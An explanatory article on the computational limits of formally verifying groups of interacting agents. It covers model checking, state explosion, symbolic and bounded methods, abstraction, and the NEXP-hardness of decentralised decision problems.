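# Computational limits on verifying the collective behaviour of many interacting AI agents

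## What it means to verify a group of agents

Formal verification means proving that a system behaves as its specification requires. Unlike testing, which checks only some of the system's possible behaviours, a proof covers all of them, including orders of events that no tester thought to try. Engineers have used such proofs for decades on chips, network protocols and operating systems. The same methods apply to groups of agents. In this literature, an agent is any component that has a local state, receives observations and chooses actions, such as a thread in an operating system or a language model that edits code through a set of tools. Problems often arise from the way agents interact. For example, two programs that behave sensibly alone can block each other forever once they share a resource.

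The main limit on verification is computation. A group can get into far more situations than any one of its members, and for some questions, theorems set a minimum on the work any algorithm must do to cover those situations. Even with unlimited computation, a proof applies only to a mathematical model of the agents. If the real agents can do something the model leaves out, such as deleting a lock file, the proof does not cover it.

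### Agents, joint states and runs

The usual model is a transition system, which consists of a set of states and the steps between them. *The Complexity of Verifying Strategic Abilities in Succinct Systems* (He, Mittelmann and colleagues, 2026) defines a version for agents. It specifies the agents, the states and which states are initial. For each agent, it gives a set of actions, the actions legal in each state and the observation the agent receives there. A transition relation fixes which states may follow when all the agents act at once, and a labelling records which basic facts hold in each state. More than one state may follow the same joint action, so the model can allow for chance or unknown details.

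Suppose several coding agents work in one repository and share two files, A and B. The files have to stay consistent with each other, so an agent must lock both before it edits either. Each agent has five local states: idle, waiting, holding A, holding B and holding both. An idle agent either stays idle or starts waiting. A waiting agent holds no lock and chooses whether to request A or B. An agent with one lock keeps it and requests the other. An agent that holds both locks edits for one step, then releases them and becomes idle. The environment is a lock manager that grants a free lock to an agent that requests it, picking one if several request it at once. Each agent sees only its own local state, so a waiting agent cannot tell whether another agent is idle or already holds A, and it must act the same way in both cases.

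The joint state consists of every agent's local state and the environment's state. In this example, the local states already determine which locks are free, so including the lock manager does not increase the number of joint states. Kim, Jamroga and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Abstractions for Model Checking Continuous-Time Multi-Agent Systems*, combine separate agent graphs in the same way, so that each node of the combined graph is a tuple with one location per agent. Their model adds clocks, and its agents move alone or in pairs that synchronise over a channel, whereas He and colleagues have every agent act at every step. In the two-file example, the group can reach the same joint states under either convention.

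A run is an infinite sequence of joint states that starts in an initial state and follows the transitions. A joint state is reachable if some run passes through it. With two agents, one run goes from (idle, idle) to (waiting, waiting) to (holding A, holding B) and stays there. This is called a deadlock, because each agent keeps trying to acquire a lock that the other will never release.

### Safety and liveness

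Temporal logic, which Amir Pnueli brought into program verification in the 1970s, states requirements on runs precisely enough for an algorithm to check them. An agent edits only when it holds both locks, so for two agents the requirement that no two edit at once is

G ¬(both₁ ∧ both₂)

G stands for "at every moment from now on", ¬ for "not" and ∧ for "and". The formula means that agent 1 never holds both locks while agent 2 also holds both locks. This is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, there is a first moment at which it does so, and the record up to that moment proves the violation, whatever happens later.

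The other requirement is that the agents never all wait for ever. "Wait" has to include holding A and holding B as well as the state named waiting, since in all of these the agent lacks a lock that it needs. The formula is

G F (idle₁ ∨ both₁ ∨ idle₂ ∨ both₂)

where F means "now or at some later moment" and ∨ means "or". Aloud: at every moment it is true that, now or later, some agent will be idle or will hold both locks. This is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens, and no finite run refutes it. A log might show agent 1 holding A and agent 2 holding B for a million steps, and for all the log reveals, one of them could give way at the next step. It takes the transition system to settle the matter, because there one can see that this joint state leads only back to itself. A checker reports such a violation as a finite path followed by a loop. The requirement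 is a weak one, incidentally. A run in which one agent edits again and again while the other starves still satisfies it.

### Four questions

People use "verify" for at least four different questions, and it is easy to mistake an answer to one for an answer to another. For the rule against simultaneous editing, the questions all have the same answer. Nothing the agents do can break that rule, because the lock manager never gives one lock to two agents. The rule against waiting forever better illustrates how the questions differ.

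Model checking is deciding by algorithm whether every run of a system of already written agents satisfies the formula. If agent 1 always locks A first and agent 2 always locks B first, the system fails, and the deadlock above is the counterexample. If both lock A first, the system satisfies the formula. No agent then holds B without also holding A, so an agent that has just locked A finds B free, locks it at the next step and edits. The same argument works for any number of agents.

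*Could some choice of behaviour by the agents break it?* This is the question to ask about agents whose programs one cannot read or does not trust. For the two files, the answer is yes. When the agents may do anything at all, answering the question means searching for one bad run, which model checking can do on a system that leaves every choice open. Finding a bad run is not enough when each agent has to follow a rule based on what it observes, or when only some of the agents are trying to cause the failure. For instance, the system has runs in which agent 1 locks A first on one attempt and B first on the next, but agent 1 cannot produce them by following a fixed rule that maps its current local state to its next action.

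Whether self-interested agents deadlock in equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own behaviour, depends on what they want. An agent that wants to edit would do better to adopt the other's locking order, so the deadlock is not an equilibrium. But if two agents each want only to stop the other from editing, neither has a reason to change, and the deadlock is an equilibrium.

*Can we construct agents that obey it?* Computer scientists call this problem synthesis. The input is the rule, along with what each agent can see and do, and the output is a program for each agent. Locking A first is a solution, and fortunately it works even though no agent sees what the others are doing. This is consistent with the earlier answer that some behaviour breaks the rule, because some designs obey the rule and others don't. A proof about one design does not carry over to agents that depart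 from it.

### Explicit and succinct descriptions

Complexity theory measures an algorithm's running time against the length of its input, so how the system is written down matters a great deal. An explicit description lists every joint state and every transition. Two agents with five local states each have 25 possible pairs of states. The locks exclude seven of these, such as the pair in which both agents hold A, leaving 18 reachable joint states. With ten agents there are 39,424 reachable joint states, and with thirty there are about 283 billion.

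A succinct description gives the agents' programs instead and leaves the joint states implicit. He and colleagues do this with Boolean variables, which are either true or false, and formulas that define the initial states, legal actions and transitions. In the file example, three variables per agent are enough to record whether it wants to edit, whether it holds A and whether it holds B. Describing thirty agents takes ninety variables, plus two for the lock manager, and the formulas fill a few pages.

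The simplest algorithm for checking the safety property starts from the initial joint state, follows every transition, marks each joint state on arrival, and raises an alarm if two agents in it hold both locks. It handles each joint state and each transition once, so its running time is proportional to the length of the explicit list. By that measure, it is about as fast as an algorithm can be. Given the succinct description of thirty agents, the same search has to generate all 283 billion joint states from an input of a few pages, and every further agent more than doubles the number. The work is the same in both cases, but it is polynomial in the length of the explicit list and exponential in the length of the succinct description.

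He and colleagues warn that the explicit measure can substantially underestimate the difficulty of verification in practice. Model checkers such as NuSMV and MCMAS use input languages that translate naturally into the succinct form, and a system with 283 billion states is too large to list by hand.

Even if a search takes exponential time, a faster method may exist. For example, the argument for locking A first took a few lines and covered groups of every size. Showing that no algorithm can always find such a shortcut requires results about all possible algorithms, and computer scientists state these results in terms of complexity classes.

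### Complexity classes

The class P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, meaning in at most some fixed power of the input length, such as n² or n³ steps. NP contains the problems in which every "yes" answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time. Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a blog post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Checking a proposed group is quick, but no known method of finding one is significantly faster than trying all the groups.

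PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The algorithm can run for a very long time because it can reuse its memory. For example, a counter with n binary digits runs through 2ⁿ values before it repeats. EXP contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in exponential time, meaning 2 raised to some polynomial in the input length. NEXP is the exponential-time counterpart of NP. It contains the problems for which every "yes" answer has a certificate, possibly exponentially long, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

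Each of these classes contains the one before it, in the order P, NP, PSPACE, EXP, NEXP. NP is inside PSPACE because an algorithm can try all the short certificates of an NP problem one at a time, reusing the same memory. PSPACE is inside EXP because a program with polynomial memory has only exponentially many configurations and loops forever if it repeats one, so if it halts, it does so within exponential time.

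A problem is hard for a class if every problem in the class can be translated into it in polynomial time. Such a translation is called a reduction. A fast algorithm for the hard problem would then give a fast algorithm for every problem in the class. A problem is complete for a class if it is hard for the class and belongs to it. The friends problem, with group size as part of the input, is NP-complete. Fortnow counts tens of thousands of other problems that are equivalent to it, so either all of them have fast algorithms or none do.

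Some of the classes have been proved to differ. The time hierarchy theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965, implies that exponential-time programs can solve some problems that polynomial-time programs cannot. The proof builds a program D that disagrees with every polynomial-time program on at least one input. D takes the text of a program as input, runs that program on its own text for at most 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer. If time runs out, D answers "no". D runs in exponential time. Suppose that some polynomial-time program always gave the same answers as D. With enough blank comments added to its text, 2ⁿ would exceed its running time. Given this longer text, D would run the program to completion and give the opposite answer, which contradicts the assumption that the two always agree. P therefore differs from EXP, and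 also from NEXP, which contains EXP.

Without the time limit, a similar argument shows that the problem is undecidable. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually halt. More time does not help with an undecidable problem, because any algorithm gives a wrong answer, or no answer, on some input.

Most theorists believe that P differs from NP and from PSPACE, and that EXP differs from NEXP, but nobody has proved any of the three. P is known to differ from EXP, so at least one class in the chain from P through NP and PSPACE to EXP must differ from the next, but nobody knows which. If P equalled NP, then EXP would also equal NEXP. One could pad the input of a NEXP problem with exponentially many blanks, so that its exponential certificate was short relative to the input, and then solve the padded problem with the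 fast NP algorithm.

AI has settled related questions, but not these. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP differs from VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP. In response, Aaronson raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 per cent (*I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, 2026). It had been 97 per cent before the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a stronger conjecture, was refuted (Computational Complexity, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). Fortnow also believes that P ≠ NP, but does not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, by human or machine.

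The complexity class in a hardness theorem affects whether the result depends on an unproven assumption. A verification problem that is hard for EXP or NEXP has no polynomial-time algorithm, whether or not P equals NP. If the problem is hard only for PSPACE, that conclusion depends on the conjecture that P ≠ PSPACE, which few theorists doubt.

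## How joint states multiply with the number of agents

Checking whether a fixed system obeys a formula means searching its joint states, so the computation required depends first on how many there are. If each of n agents has five local states, the group has at most 5ⁿ joint states, which is 125 for three agents, 9,765,625 for ten and about 8 × 10⁶⁹ for a hundred. Each new agent adds a few lines to the description of the system and multiplies this bound by five. Computer scientists call this growth "state explosion".

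The actual number of joint states in the file example is smaller, because the locks rule out most combinations. There are 2ⁿ joint states in which nobody holds a lock, 3n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ in which a single agent holds A, B or both, and n(n − 1) × 2ⁿ⁻² in which one agent holds A and another holds B. The total is (n + 1)(n + 4) × 2ⁿ⁻², or 56 for three agents and about 3.3 × 10³³ for a hundred. A computer that visited a billion joint states per second would need about 10¹⁷ years for a hundred agents. The locks lower the base of the exponential from five to about two, but the number of joint states still grows exponentially with the number of agents.

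### One interleaving and the others

An interleaving is one particular order in which the agents take their steps. If the two agents move one at a time, starting from (idle, idle), this interleaving ends in the deadlock:

1. Agent 1 starts waiting: (waiting, idle).
2. Agent 2 starts waiting: (waiting, waiting).
3. Agent 1 requests A and gets it: (holding A, waiting).
4. Agent 2 requests B and gets it: (holding A, holding B).

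The deadlock depends on which agent moves fourth. If agent 1 had moved again, it would have locked B, edited the files and released both locks. A model checker tries both orders. It also records which state each joint state was reached from, so it can print the path to the deadlock when it finds it.

By contrast, the first two steps can be swapped and still lead to (waiting, waiting). If ten idle agents each start waiting, they can do so in 10! = 3,628,800 orders. These orders pass through 1,024 joint states and all end in the same one. Some of the explosion therefore comes from distinctions that don't affect the outcome, and a good algorithm can skip them. The question is whether a good enough algorithm could always skip nearly all the joint states.

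### Agents as memory cells

The evidence that it could not comes from a simpler problem, which is to decide whether there is a string that several finite automata all accept. A finite automaton is a machine with finitely many states that reads a string one symbol at a time and accepts or rejects it. The product of several automata is a machine whose states are tuples with one state per automaton. Such a string exists exactly when the product can reach a tuple in which every automaton accepts. Dexter Kozen proved in 1977 that this problem is PSPACE-complete.

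The problem belongs to PSPACE despite the number of joint states. As Wehar (2025) explains in *Unconditional Time and Space Complexity Lower Bounds for Intersection Non-Emptiness*, a search that guesses its path step by step has to store only the current joint state and a step counter. For a hundred agents with five local states each, that is 300 bits for the joint state and 233 for the counter. Walter Savitch showed in 1970 how to do without the guessing. To find out whether joint state Y is reachable from X within a given number of steps, his method tries every joint state as a midpoint and checks each half of the path in the same way, reusing the memory. For the hundred agents, the recursion goes 233 levels deep and fits in under 30 kilobytes, but it would take far longer than the plain search, so the method is of no practical use.

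The other half of the proof shows that the problem is at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE. Kupferman, Vardi and Wolper (1999), in *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Branching-Time Model Checking*, give a version for communicating processes. They start from a Turing machine, an idealised computer whose head moves along a tape of cells, reading and writing one symbol at a time according to a finite table of rules. They build one agent for each of the s cells the machine uses. An agent's local state is the symbol in its cell and, if the head is there, the machine's current state.

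Suppose that three cells contain 0, 1 and 1, and that the head is on the second cell in state q. The rule for reading 1 in state q is to write 0, move right and switch to state r. The three agents then go

from 0, (q, 1), 1 to 0, 0, (r, 1).

The second and third agents change together through a shared action that passes on the new state r, while the first does nothing. Each reachable joint state is a snapshot of the machine's computation, and the group can reach a joint state containing an accepting state exactly when the machine accepts. The translation is short, since a machine with ten states and three symbols needs 33 local states per agent, however long the tape is. Reachability is therefore PSPACE-hard.

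Each of these agents is simple. The difficulty comes from coupling them, which lets them act together as the memory of a general computer. Simplifying the agents further does not necessarily help. *Star-free* languages are a restricted class of sets of strings, in which membership cannot depend on properties such as whether a symbol occurs an even number of times. *On the Complexity of Intersection Non-emptiness for Star-Free Language Classes* (2021) shows that the problem stays PSPACE-complete even for automata that accept only languages from low levels of this class.

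The result also holds for richer requirements. Branching-time logics can express "on every run from here" or "on some run from here" at any joint state. For two of them, CTL and its extension CTL*, Kupferman and colleagues give algorithms whose running time is linear in the size of the explicit system, although for CTL* it is exponential in the length of the formula. When the input is the component processes, checking either logic is PSPACE-complete, even for one fixed formula, because the Turing machine proof needs only "some run reaches an accepting state".

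A third logic, the μ-calculus, is harder to check. Its formulas can alternate without limit between "some next step" and "every next step", as in a game where two players take turns. Checking a fixed μ-calculus formula on composed processes is EXP-complete in the size of the processes, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm.

For plain reachability, mathematicians can prove only a much weaker lower bound without relying on a conjecture. Wehar shows that the automata problem needs close to n² steps on inputs of length n. The proof combines an earlier bound on memory with Ryan Williams's 2025 theorem that a computation of t steps can run in roughly √t memory. This bound is far below an exponential, but a conjecture that Takumi Kasai and Shigeki Iwata made in 1985 would close most of the gap. If it holds, no algorithm solves the problem for k automata in time nᵏ⁻ᵋ, for any fixed ε above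 zero. No known algorithm comes close to contradicting this. A product of k automata with n states each can have about n²ᵏ transitions. *Intersecting Dense Automata* (2026) reduces the time to nᵏ⁺¹ by building a sparser product, which is a large saving but leaves k in the exponent.

If P differs from PSPACE, no method can be exact, fully automatic and fast on every system. Practical tools exploit some regularity that many real systems have, and they slow down or stop without an answer when it is missing. Verifying language-model agents involves similar compromises. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and found no approach that was sound, complete and scalable while also preserving the meaning of the requirements and the usefulness of the agents.

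### Binary decision diagrams

Symbolic model checking handles joint states in sets instead of one at a time. A binary decision diagram represents such a set as a graph that branches on the Boolean variables in a fixed order, with one branch for "true" and one for "false". Branches that would continue in the same way share a single continuation. The checker computes the diagram for all states reachable within one step, then within two, and so on until no new states appear.

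The file example suits this method very well. If the diagram goes through the agents one after another, what later agents may do depends only on whether an earlier agent holds A and whether an earlier agent holds B. That leaves four situations to distinguish at each agent, so fewer than 3,000 nodes can represent all 3.3 × 10³³ reachable joint states of a hundred agents.

If thirty agents hold thirty files, one each, then halfway through the agents the diagram needs a separate node for every set of fifteen files that could already be taken. There are 155,117,520 such sets. A better order of variables sometimes helps, but Randal Bryant proved in 1991 that the diagram for multiplying two binary numbers grows exponentially with the length of the numbers in every order. The method is therefore poorly suited to agents whose behaviour depends on products of large numbers.

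Published measurements show both the strength and the fragility. Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2013), in *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems*, used MCMAS, a checker based on decision diagrams, on robots that each move along their own track with a slightly faulty position sensor. They asked whether a robot that halts always knows that every other robot is in its goal region. Thirty robots had 1.26 × 10²⁷ joint states and took 18 seconds. Sixty had 3.59 × 10⁵⁷ and took 868 seconds, so the number of states grew by a factor of about 10³⁰ and the time by less than 50. With ninety robots, MCMAS had not finished building the model after an hour. (The paper's own contribution is a method that settles the question for any number of identical robots.)

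The number of variables in a model is not, on its own, a good guide to how long the model takes to check. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2017) reports that its tool took about 50 minutes to check a model with 2,253 variables, in which 250 cryptographers at dinner try to learn whether one of them has paid, without revealing who. A card game with 14 cards and only 129 variables took almost five hours, and with 16 cards the tool had not finished after a day. The order of the variables can matter just as much. For a horse-racing puzzle with 40 horses, one order led to an answer in under four minutes and another to a timeout at 24 hours.

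Those last runs tested what a player can bring about. This kind of question is harder, and tools can sometimes handle only far fewer states when answering it. For one such question, *ATL*AS* (2025) reports that an explicit checker took more than 27 hours on nearly 500,000 states, while a symbolic checker took under an hour and a half on over three million.

### Bounded checking

Bounded model checking looks only for violations within a fixed number of steps, k. It writes the existence of such a violation as one large Boolean formula,

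Init(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ Bad(sₖ)

where s₀ to sₖ are copies of the variables that describe a joint state. The checker passes the formula to a SAT solver, a program that searches for values that make a Boolean formula true. If the solver finds some, they spell out the bad run. For a liveness property the formula must also require the run to close into a loop.

With thirty agents and two files, each copy has 92 variables. When all the agents move at once, two of them can block each other after two steps, so three copies are enough, with 276 variables in total. The solver does not have to list the 283 billion joint states. As long as k stays polynomial in the length of the description, the problem is in NP. NP problems can also be hard, but SAT solvers do well on many large formulas from engineering.

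This approach helps when bugs can be reached in a few steps from the start, as many can, but not when they take many steps to reach. Suppose each of thirty agents holds one digit of a binary counter that starts at zero, and the system fails when every digit is 1. The failure comes after 1,073,741,823 steps, so a check of the first 1,000 finds nothing wrong. Finding no violation proves that a property holds only if k is large enough to cover every reachable joint state, which for this counter means over a billion copies of the variables. Some properties can be proved with a smaller k, but not with the SAT formula alone. Lomuscio and colleagues contrast this partial exploration with the full exploration that decision diagrams require, and conclude from several comparisons that each method does better on some systems.

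### Partial-order reduction

The ten agents can start waiting in millions of different orders, all of which lead to the same joint state. In *A Partial Approach to Model Checking*, Godefroid and Wolper (1991) developed an early method that avoids exploring every order. Two steps are independent if neither prevents the other and both orders lead to the same joint state. When runs differ only in the order of independent steps, the checker needs to explore only one of them, provided that the formula does not depend on that order. In the example, it visits 11 joint states instead of 1,024.

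The saving disappears when the agents keep interfering with one another. If ten agents each add a line to a shared log, every order produces a different log, so there are 3,628,800 distinct final joint states. Requests for the same lock also conflict, which is why the order of the later steps decided whether the two agents deadlocked. There is also no saving when all agents move at every step, as in the model of He and colleagues, because such a system has no interleavings.

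### Abstraction

Abstraction removes detail from the model before the search starts. The usual form is an over-approximation, which allows every behaviour of the original model and perhaps some others. So if no run of the simpler model breaks a rule, no run of the original does. But a violation in the simpler model may be a false alarm. For example, if the simpler model omits the variable that records whether lock A is free, its lock manager may grant A to two agents at once. The checker will then report a breach of the rule against simultaneous editing, even though that breach could never happen in the real system.

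Kim and colleagues tested abstraction on a model based on Estonian elections. Voters can vote by post, online or on paper, and each method has its own time window. An authority records the votes, and a coercer punishes voters who disobey. One rule was that a voter can escape punishment only by abstaining, as the coercer ordered. The table gives the number of states and the running time for one candidate, without re-voting, on a machine with 32 gigabytes of memory. The states are those of the Uppaal checker, which groups clock readings together. The first abstraction drops the vote count, the turnout and each voter's voting method. The second also drops the record of votes and punishments for all but one voter.

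| Voters | Full model | First abstraction | Second abstraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 270,000 (1 s) | 14,000 (under 1 s) | 5,300 (under 1 s) |
| 4 | 13 million (59 s) | 250,000 (1 s) | 58,000 (under 1 s) |
| 5 | out of memory | 4.4 million (24 s) | 620,000 (5 s) |
| 6 | out of memory | 77 million (541 s) | 6.3 million (67 s) |
| 7 | out of memory | out of memory | 64 million (821 s) |

Each additional voter multiplies the number of states by nearly 50 in the full model, by about 18 after the first abstraction and by 10 or 11 after the second. As with the locks, abstraction lowers the base of the exponential but leaves the exponent unchanged. Being able to handle three more voters helps when checking a small protocol, but with a second candidate even the coarser abstraction ran out of memory at seven voters.

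How much abstraction helps depends on which variables are removed. When Kim and colleagues removed only the vote count and the turnout, the number of states did not change. This is probably because the voters' own variables already determine both numbers, just as the agents' local states determine which locks are free. Kim and colleagues see no easy way to automate the choice and recommend asking someone who knows the system. Abstraction also helps little when the rule depends on nearly every variable, as a rule about who wins the election depends on every vote.

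Finding a violation was much easier than proving that there was none. When the model allowed re-voting, the checker took under a second in every configuration to find a run that broke the abstention rule. For a similar rule about forced participation, which held, the checker ran out of memory at four voters on the full model with re-voting.

Agents that move through physical space have infinitely many joint states, so some approximation is hard to avoid. *Verse* (Li, Braught and colleagues, 2026) treats cars and drones as agents with a few modes, such as cruising or changing lane, and continuous quantities, such as position and speed. Its tool computes sets that contain every position the agents could reach, and expands only the combinations of modes that arise. The paper also proves that, under a certain condition, the order of simultaneous mode changes does not matter. On a laptop, the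 tool verified a scenario with seven agents and 37 modes in 90 seconds. In multi-agent tests it ran about ten times faster than JuliaReach, an established tool for such systems, but its sets were looser, which makes false collision warnings more likely.

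## Decentralised decision problems and why they are hard

Model checking handles agents whose programs are fixed, or agents that may do anything. The problem is harder when the programs are unknown but each agent can act only on what it has observed. If chance plays a part, verification means finding the highest probability of failure that the agents could cause. Planning researchers study the same problem to find the rules under which a team of robots performs best. Their results carry over to verification because causing a failure can be treated as the reward.

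### The Dec-POMDP

The standard model is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2000), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, defined it and proved the main theorem about it. For two agents, it consists of

- a finite set S of joint states, including an initial state s₀
- a finite set of actions for each agent, A₁ and A₂
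- the probability P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) that actions a₁ and a₂ lead from s to s′
- a reward R(s, a₁, a₂, s′), which the agents share
- a finite set of observations for each agent, Ω₁ and Ω₂, and the probability O(o₁, o₂ | s, a₁, a₂, s′) that the agents observe o₁ and o₂ after that step
- a horizon T, which is the number of steps, and a threshold K.

A local policy δᵢ assigns an action to every sequence of observations that agent i could have made. The agents therefore have perfect recall and can count steps, but neither sees what the other observes. A joint policy δ = (δ₁, δ₂) contains one local policy per agent, and its value V(δ) is the expected sum of the rewards over T steps. The decision problem is to determine whether some joint policy has V(δ) ≥ K. Whoever chooses the joint policy knows all the tables and can coordinate the two local policies in advance.

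Random choices by the agents do not help. *Dependency Stochastic Boolean Satisfiability* (2019) notes that every Dec-POMDP with a finite horizon has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic. If agent 1 tosses a coin to choose between two local policies while agent 2's policy stays fixed, the expected reward is the average of the expected rewards from agent 1's two policies, so at least one of those policies does at least as well as tossing the coin.

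### One observer or two

Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis established the complexity of the single-agent cases in 1987, for horizons shorter than the number of states. If the agent always sees the state, the model is an ordinary Markov decision process, and the decision problem is P-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems solvable in polynomial time. One polynomial-time algorithm finds the best action in each state at the last step, then at the step before, and so on back to the first. The resulting policy is a table with one entry per state and time step.

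If the agent gets only partial observations, its best action can depend on everything it has observed, and the problem is PSPACE-complete. With two possible observations and 50 steps, a policy has to cover about 10¹⁵ histories. An algorithm can still solve the problem in polynomial memory because the best continuation after one history does not depend on what the agent would have done after a different one. It can therefore explore the tree of histories one branch at a time and reuse the same memory.

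With two agents, the branches are no longer independent. After a given history, agent 1 does not know what agent 2 has observed, so its action has to suit every history that agent 2 might have. The same is true for agent 2. Changing one entry in one agent's table can change the best choice for every entry in the other's, so the obvious method compares whole tables. An agent with a actions and o observations has a^((oᵀ−1)/(o−1)) local policies over T steps. With three actions and two observations, that is 27 policies for two steps, 2,187 for three and about 10⁴⁸⁸ for ten.

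Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman proved that the decision problem for two or more agents is NEXP-complete when T is smaller than the number of states, so it provably has no polynomial-time algorithm. The theorem takes an explicit description as input, so the hardness does not come from state explosion and can arise with only two agents and a modest list of states.

Membership in NEXP is easier to prove than hardness. The certificate is the joint policy, written as two tables. Since every history is shorter than the number of states, the tables have at most exponentially many entries, and an algorithm can compute the policy's expected reward in exponential time. This argument can fail for longer horizons, because if the input gives T in binary, a history can be exponentially long and a table doubly exponential in size. In the 2002 journal version, Bernstein, Givan and colleagues listed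 tight upper bounds for arbitrary horizons as an open problem.

### The tiling proof

The other half of the proof translates a tiling puzzle into a Dec-POMDP. The input to the puzzle is a set of tile types, a list of pairs that may stand side by side, a list of pairs that may stand one above the other, and a width n. The puzzle is to decide whether tiles of these types can fill an n × n grid so that all neighbouring pairs are allowed, with a particular tile in the upper left corner. This puzzle is NEXP-complete. The rows can represent successive snapshots of a Turing machine's tape, with the lists of pairs encoding its rules. The input gives n in binary, so 51 digits are enough to specify a grid of 2¹⁰⁰ cells.

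In the Dec-POMDP, the environment draws two grid positions at random, (i₁, j₁) for agent 1 and (i₂, j₂) for agent 2, where i is the column and j is the row. Suppose n is a power of two.

1. For 4 log₂ n steps, the environment tosses a fair coin. The tosses supply the binary digits of i₁ and i₂ in alternation, starting from the least significant, and then those of j₁ and j₂. Each agent sees only the digits of its own position and has nothing to decide.
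2. Each agent names a tile for its position.
3. The agents get a reward of 0 if they pass every check that applies, and −1 otherwise.

The agents' answers must pass four checks. If the positions are equal, the tiles must be the same. If agent 1's position is the upper left corner, it must name the corner tile. If agent 1's position is immediately to the left of agent 2's, agent 1's tile must be allowed to the left of agent 2's. If it is immediately above, agent 1's tile must be allowed above agent 2's.

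The environment cannot store the positions, because that would take n⁴ states and make the translation exponentially long. It keeps only the last digit, the number of steps so far and enough information to decide which checks apply. This is enough because the digits are read from the least significant end. Adding one to a binary number turns the 1s at its end into 0s and the next 0 into a 1, as when 0111 becomes 1000. The digit pairs of i₁ and i₁ + 1 are then zero or more (1, 0) pairs, followed by one (0, 1) and then equal pairs. A finite automaton with a few states can recognise this pattern, and the total number of states grows only as a power of log n.

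If the puzzle has a solution, both agents can use it as their table and always get a reward of 0. Conversely, if some joint policy has an expected reward of 0, the agents must pass the checks for every pair of positions, because each pair comes up with probability 1/n⁴. The check on equal positions then forces the two tables to be identical, and the other checks make the shared table a solution. An algorithm that decides whether the agents can reach K = 0 therefore also decides whether the puzzle has a solution.

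### A 2 × 2 grid

With n = 2, the environment tosses four coins to choose one of 16 equally likely pairs of positions. Suppose that the tiles are white or black, the corner tile is white, and neighbours must differ in colour. The solution has white then black in the top row and black then white in the bottom row. If both agents use it, they never fail a check.

If the vertical rule instead allows only a white tile above a black one, the puzzle has no solution. The upper left tile must be white, so the upper right must be black, and no tile may go below a black one. If both agents keep the chessboard, they fail only when agent 1's position is the upper right and agent 2's is the lower right, so their expected reward is −1/16. No joint policy does better, because one that never failed would give a solution to the puzzle.

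The agents could instead use different tables. If agent 1 always names white and agent 2 always names black, they pass every neighbour check. But they fail whenever they get the same position, which happens in four of the 16 cases, so their expected reward is −1/4.

If the agents could tell each other their positions, the task would be trivial. Both would name white when their positions were equal, and otherwise one would name white and the other black. This would earn 0 every time, even on a puzzle that has no solution. The agents have to commit to a consistent tiling only because neither knows the other's position.

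This construction hides some facts about the state from both agents, but NEXP-hardness does not require facts hidden from the whole team. It also holds for Dec-MDPs, which are Dec-POMDPs in which the agents' combined observations determine the state. The 2000 paper covers Dec-MDPs with three or more agents by adding an agent that observes the whole state but has only one action. The journal version extends the result to two agents. In that version, the environment stores one digit of each position. After the agents name their tiles, they repeat their positions digit by digit, and the environment uses these digits to determine which checks apply. An agent that gives a wrong digit risks a penalty because it does not know which digit was stored.

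### Interactive proofs and approximation

The same jump from PSPACE to NEXP was already known from interactive proofs, in which a verifier with limited time and a source of random numbers questions a prover who has unlimited computing power and may lie. With one prover, the problems that can be verified this way are exactly those in PSPACE. Babai, Fortnow and Lund (1991), in *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, proved that the class grows to NEXP with two provers who cannot communicate, because the verifier can check their answers against each other. In the tiling proof, the environment acts as the verifier and the agents as the provers.

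The two results differ in how much the agents' success drops when the answer is no, and this matters for verification. In the tiling proof, a puzzle without a solution may lower the agents' average score by only 1/n⁴ of a point. For a grid of 2¹⁰⁰ cells that is 2⁻²⁰⁰, an error that an engineer would accept. In the proof of Babai and colleagues the drop is large, because the provers can convince the verifier of a true statement with probability close to 1 but of a false one only with probability close to 0.

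In *The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein used multi-prover proofs to model groups of agents, and found that even finding a joint policy whose value is guaranteed to be close to the best possible is NEXP-hard. Approximation therefore does not remove the difficulty in general, although it may for particular systems.

### What the theorem means for verification

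Suppose a Dec-POMDP has a set of bad states that the system can never leave, and the reward is 1 for entering a bad state and 0 otherwise. The value of a joint policy is then the probability that it leads to a bad state within T steps. Three verification questions about this model differ greatly in how much computation they require.

A graph search is enough to determine whether the agents can reach a bad state with positive probability. If the graph of joint states contains a path of at most T steps to a bad state, each agent can perform its actions along that path in order, whatever it observes. Random transitions may take the agents off the path, but they follow it to the end with some positive probability. If no such path exists, no joint policy can reach a bad state within T steps. The answer is therefore the same whether or not the agents share their observations, and proving that failure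 is impossible is no harder than in ordinary model checking.

The NEXP theorem applies to the question of whether no joint policy reaches a bad state with probability above p. Suppose the bad event in the tiling construction is that the agents pass every check. If the puzzle has a solution, the agents can make this event certain. If not, its probability is at most 1 − 1/n⁴. Certifying the bound p = 1 − 1/n⁴ is therefore the same as proving that the puzzle has no solution. For the second 2 × 2 grid, the exact bound is 15/16. The problem is also hard for bounds well below 1, because adding a first step that usually leads to a safe state scales all the probabilities down.

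A verifier also needs the opposite answer from a planner. The planner wants a "yes", and the joint policy certifies it. A "no" is a claim about every joint policy, and nobody knows whether every correct "no" has a certificate that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

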